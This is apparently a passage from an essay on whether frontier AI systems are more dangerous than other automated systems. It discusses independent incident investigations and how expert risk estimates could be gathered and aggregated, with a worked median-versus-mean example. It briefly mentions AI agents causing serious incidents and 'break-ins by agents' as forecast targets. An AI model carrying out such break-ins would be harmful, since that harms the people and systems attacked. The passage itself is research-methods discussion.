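Failures that happen in private can't be assessed unless someone has the right to investigate them. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents, according to The Decoder. METR does such work and so has an interest in the proposal, but it addresses a real weakness, since laboratories otherwise choose which of their own failures to publish. If investigations covered only the laboratories, the comparison with other automated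 systems would still be uneven. Outsiders would learn more about frontier systems, which might then look worse simply because they had been examined more thoroughly.

### Asking experts

When researchers can't get a probability from records, they often ask experts for one, but surveys about AI don't always include a question that helps here. According to an automated summary in the OECD monitor, 87 per cent of the market participants surveyed for the US Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability cited AI as a concern. This shows how widespread the worry is in finance, but not whether participants would be more worried about a laboratory's model than about a bank's own software. Some may have been thinking of a fall in the price of AI shares.

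Bengio's group used work from the Forecasting Research Institute to describe how AI might develop, but the group's report covers only general-purpose AI. It is unclear whether anyone has asked a panel of experts to directly compare the laboratories with other deployed systems.

A useful survey would have to define the two groups, set a date and a threshold for harm, and specify who is to blame when a bank runs a laboratory's model and it causes harm. It would also need separate questions about the probability and the size of the harm, since "more dangerous" could refer to either.

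The result could depend on how experts' estimates are combined. For example, if 90 experts put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from frontier systems at 0.1 per cent and ten put it at 10 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent, which gives an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The average is 1.09 per cent, which gives $10.9 billion. If other deployed systems cause $10 billion in losses a year, they are the greater danger when the median is used, but frontier systems are when the average is used.

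The choice of experts also matters. People who test frontier models look for what a model might do, while accident investigators study what ordinary systems have done, and each group probably knows too little about the other's subject. Researchers could have both groups read the same evidence and explain their estimates to each other before answering again. They could also ask for forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as the number of severe outages or of break-ins by agents, and give more weight to the experts who are right. Accurate forecasts would not prove that an expert's estimate of a once-in-a-century event was good, but repeated failure would be a reason to doubt it.
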